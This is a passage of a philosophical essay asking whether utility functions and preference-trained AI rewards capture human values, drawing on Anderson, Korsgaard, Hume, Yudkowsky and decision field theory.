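Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a similar objection to how AI systems are commonly trained, which is by collecting people's choices between pairs of responses and fitting a reward to them. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, many of which involve "thick" concepts, which describe and evaluate at the same time. For example, calling a remark cruel condemns it and conveys what sort of remark it was, but both are lost if the data record only that someone preferred a different remark.

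Suppose a user prefers response B to response A because A was condescending, and A was also longer. A system that learns only that B won may learn that she likes short answers, whereas one that had learned what condescension is could recognise it in an answer of any length. A defender of utility functions can rightly reply that enough comparisons, with length and condescension varied separately, would lead to the right function, just as enough situations separated the three donors. But comparisons are limited, and a stated reason can replace a great many of them.

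Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend that systems learn evaluative concepts and use them to work out what people would prefer. They think fitting a single reward suits only narrow tasks, where people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson raises a deeper objection to a single scale, which is that people value things in different ways and not only to different degrees. They love their friends, respect strangers, admire paintings and use tools. Suppose a woman would pay up to $3,000 to save her dog's life, and the same to save her car from the scrapyard. By that measure, the two losses are equally bad. But another car of the same model would make up for losing hers, while another dog of the same breed wouldn't, and only the dog's death calls for grief.

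A utility function can predict that she won't accept a replacement if its outcomes distinguish "this dog" from "a dog of this breed". But it still represents what Anderson sees as an attitude with only a number, and the same number can accompany grief in one case and annoyance in another. Schroeder also sees some promise in the idea that judging something good guides hope and regret as well as choice. Utility theory was designed to describe choices, so it isn't wrong to leave these attitudes out, but it would be a mistake to treat a person's utility function as a complete account of what she values.

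### Can reason judge ends?

An agent that ranks lotteries by how much pain they would cause can satisfy the four axioms. Followers of David Hume don't think this reveals a gap in the theory of rationality. Hume held that we use reason to learn what the facts are and which means will work, and that a preference is contrary to reason only if it depends on a mistake about one of these. By this standard, even someone who would let the world end to spare himself a scratch needn't be irrational, and a well-informed torturer with consistent preferences is wicked but has made no error of reasoning.

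Anderson disagrees. In her view, a rational act is one that adequately expresses reasonable attitudes towards people and things, and consistency alone doesn't make an attitude reasonable. The torturer's delight in pain is the wrong response to a person, however well he plans. She also thinks it matters that the flood victims eat because the victims matter. The value of the outcome therefore depends on the value of the people in it, which reverses the order of explanation that a utility function suggests.

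Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher in Kant's tradition, starts from the premise, which many Humeans accept, that people ought to take the means to their ends. Suppose a man says his end is to get fit, but he never exercises. If his ends are just whatever he is moved to pursue, we should conclude that his real end was to rest. On this view, nobody could fail to take the means to his ends, so the requirement to take them would be empty. For it to be a real requirement, he must be able to hold himself to an end when he doesn't feel like pursuing it. Korsgaard thinks he can do this only if he regards the end as worth pursuing, so reasons about means depend on reasons about ends. Her objection to the Humean closely resembles Broome's emptiness problem.

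A Humean can answer that people have settled desires as well as passing urges, and that the man fails when he gives in to an urge to stay on the sofa despite his settled desire to be fit. This gives him a standard to fall short of, without any judgement that fitness is worth wanting. The Humean can explain reflection in the same way. If Ben becomes ashamed of his love of praise, his desire to be a decent person conflicts with his desire for praise. Korsgaard's supporters will then ask why the settled desire has authority over the urge, if it is only a desire that lasts longer.

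The central question is whether someone can have a reason to care about something that none of her existing desires would lead her to care about, however consistent and well informed they are. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can't settle this, because it takes preferences as given, wherever they came from.

People who build AI systems can partly avoid the question of whether cruelty is irrational. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. An assistant that followed them could refuse a cruel request even if cruelty were rational.

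### The case for an empty form

Defenders of utility functions reply that the form is supposed to be neutral about what an agent values. We can use the same arithmetic to count coins and casualties without implying that they matter equally. Yudkowsky's *Fake Utility Functions* (2007) criticises people who believe that one simple goal, such as maximising complexity, would make a superintelligent machine safe. He points out that a utility function can have any number of terms, and a human one would need a great many. A mother's love for her daughter doesn't derive from some more basic goal. If a machine gave people everything they wanted except control over their own lives, the result could be dreadful, even though only one value was missing.

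This answers the charge that a utility function must reduce human values to something simple. But Yudkowsky's argument shows why we need a person's reasons to write the function down. Someone who wants a machine to maximise complexity might say that it would protect parental love, because relationships between parents and children are complex. Yudkowsky replies that the machine would go on to look for something more complex. If the person recommends complexity because it would protect love, then love is what he really values. Since he approves of both, we have to ask him which justifies the other to find this out.

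A nurse and a torturer both have utility functions, but this doesn't make their values equally good, so the charge that the form treats all values as equal is logically mistaken. Nor does having utility functions put their values on a common scale, since the zero and unit of each function are arbitrary. If a government adds up everyone's scores and gives the torturer's pleasure the same weight as his victim's pain, it has made an ethical decision that the utility functions didn't settle. Murray's treatment of distribution is a warning that people can make such decisions almost without noticing, by leaving a default in place.

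Some critics think that certain values don't belong in the utility function. *Conceptual problems with utility functions*, an essay from an online forum, considers the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a split of $10 and a responder accepts or rejects it. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. If she is known to refuse anything below $4, the proposer does best to offer $4, and the same holds for $6. In either case, neither player could gain by changing strategy alone, so their scores for money don't determine what they will do. Real people use their sense of fairness, and the essay concludes that fairness is part of how people decide as well as part of what they want.

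One commenter objected that we could put fairness into the function. If a player loses 3 points whenever she accepts an unfair split, an offer of $2 is worth −1 to her, so she will reject it. The author replied that the new scores define a new game, in which the players may again need something outside the scores to settle what they do. The scores do leave this gap, but custom or luck could fill it as well as fairness could. The gap limits what we can predict from several agents' utility functions together, but it doesn't show that any of the agents lacks a utility function.

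### Values that change on reflection

A utility function is most clearly inadequate for describing people who are still making up their minds. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* quotes Van Gelder's 1995 complaint that utility theory doesn't explain what motivates people to value things, treats their utilities as fixed, and has no serious account of deliberation.

The essay describes an alternative, decision field theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend published in 1993. A person's attention moves back and forth between the possible results of each option. Each result she considers adds support for an option, and she chooses the first option to get enough. When she is in a hurry, she needs less support before choosing, so she is more likely to stick with the status quo and less likely to find the better option. A fixed score for each option can't predict that her choice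 will depend on how long she thinks. Commenters replied that economists predict a lot with much simpler models, for example that people buy less of something when its price rises. Both sides may be right, because a model that predicts crowds of shoppers well can still do badly with one person facing a hard decision.

Even decision field theory, as the essay describes it, keeps the value of each result fixed. But suppose Ben visits the flooded town, meets the victims, and comes to care about them more than about praise. One utility function fits him before the visit and another fits him afterwards, but neither describes the change. If he had been a strict maximiser and had known what the visit would do to him, he would have stayed at home, because it would lead him to give in secret, and secret gifts are a waste of money by his original utility function. A commenter on *Fake Utility Functions*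 argued more generally that an agent that maximises a utility function will never knowingly change it. But people often seek out experiences and arguments that they expect to change what they care about.

The best reply treats reflection as a way of getting information. Suppose Ben wants whatever he would want after thinking carefully, but isn't sure what that is. He thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that he would still want praise, and a 40 per cent chance that he would want to help the victims. He can spend the evening at a gala, which is worth 10 if he would want praise and 0 if he would want to help, or working in a shelter, where the values are reversed. If he chooses now, the gala is the better bet, with an expected utility of 6. If he reflects first, he can be sure of 10, so reflecting is worth up to 4 points to him. The cook makes the same calculation when she tests an egg. Ben's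 utility function stays the same throughout, and he only learns more about which option ranks higher on it.

This works if there is a fact about what Ben would want after reflection. But a long talk with a priest might lead him to one set of values and a long talk with an economist to another, and he might be content with either. Then there would be no single answer for him to discover. We could still fit whatever he ends up doing by assigning scores to whole histories, including the conversations he has, but that takes us back to a function that fits any behaviour.

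Ben may say that he used to care about the wrong thing, but neither his old score nor his new one measures what he thinks he has learned. The old score shows that he has become worse at getting praise. The new score shows that he has improved, but it would also show that if the visit had left him caring only about yachts.
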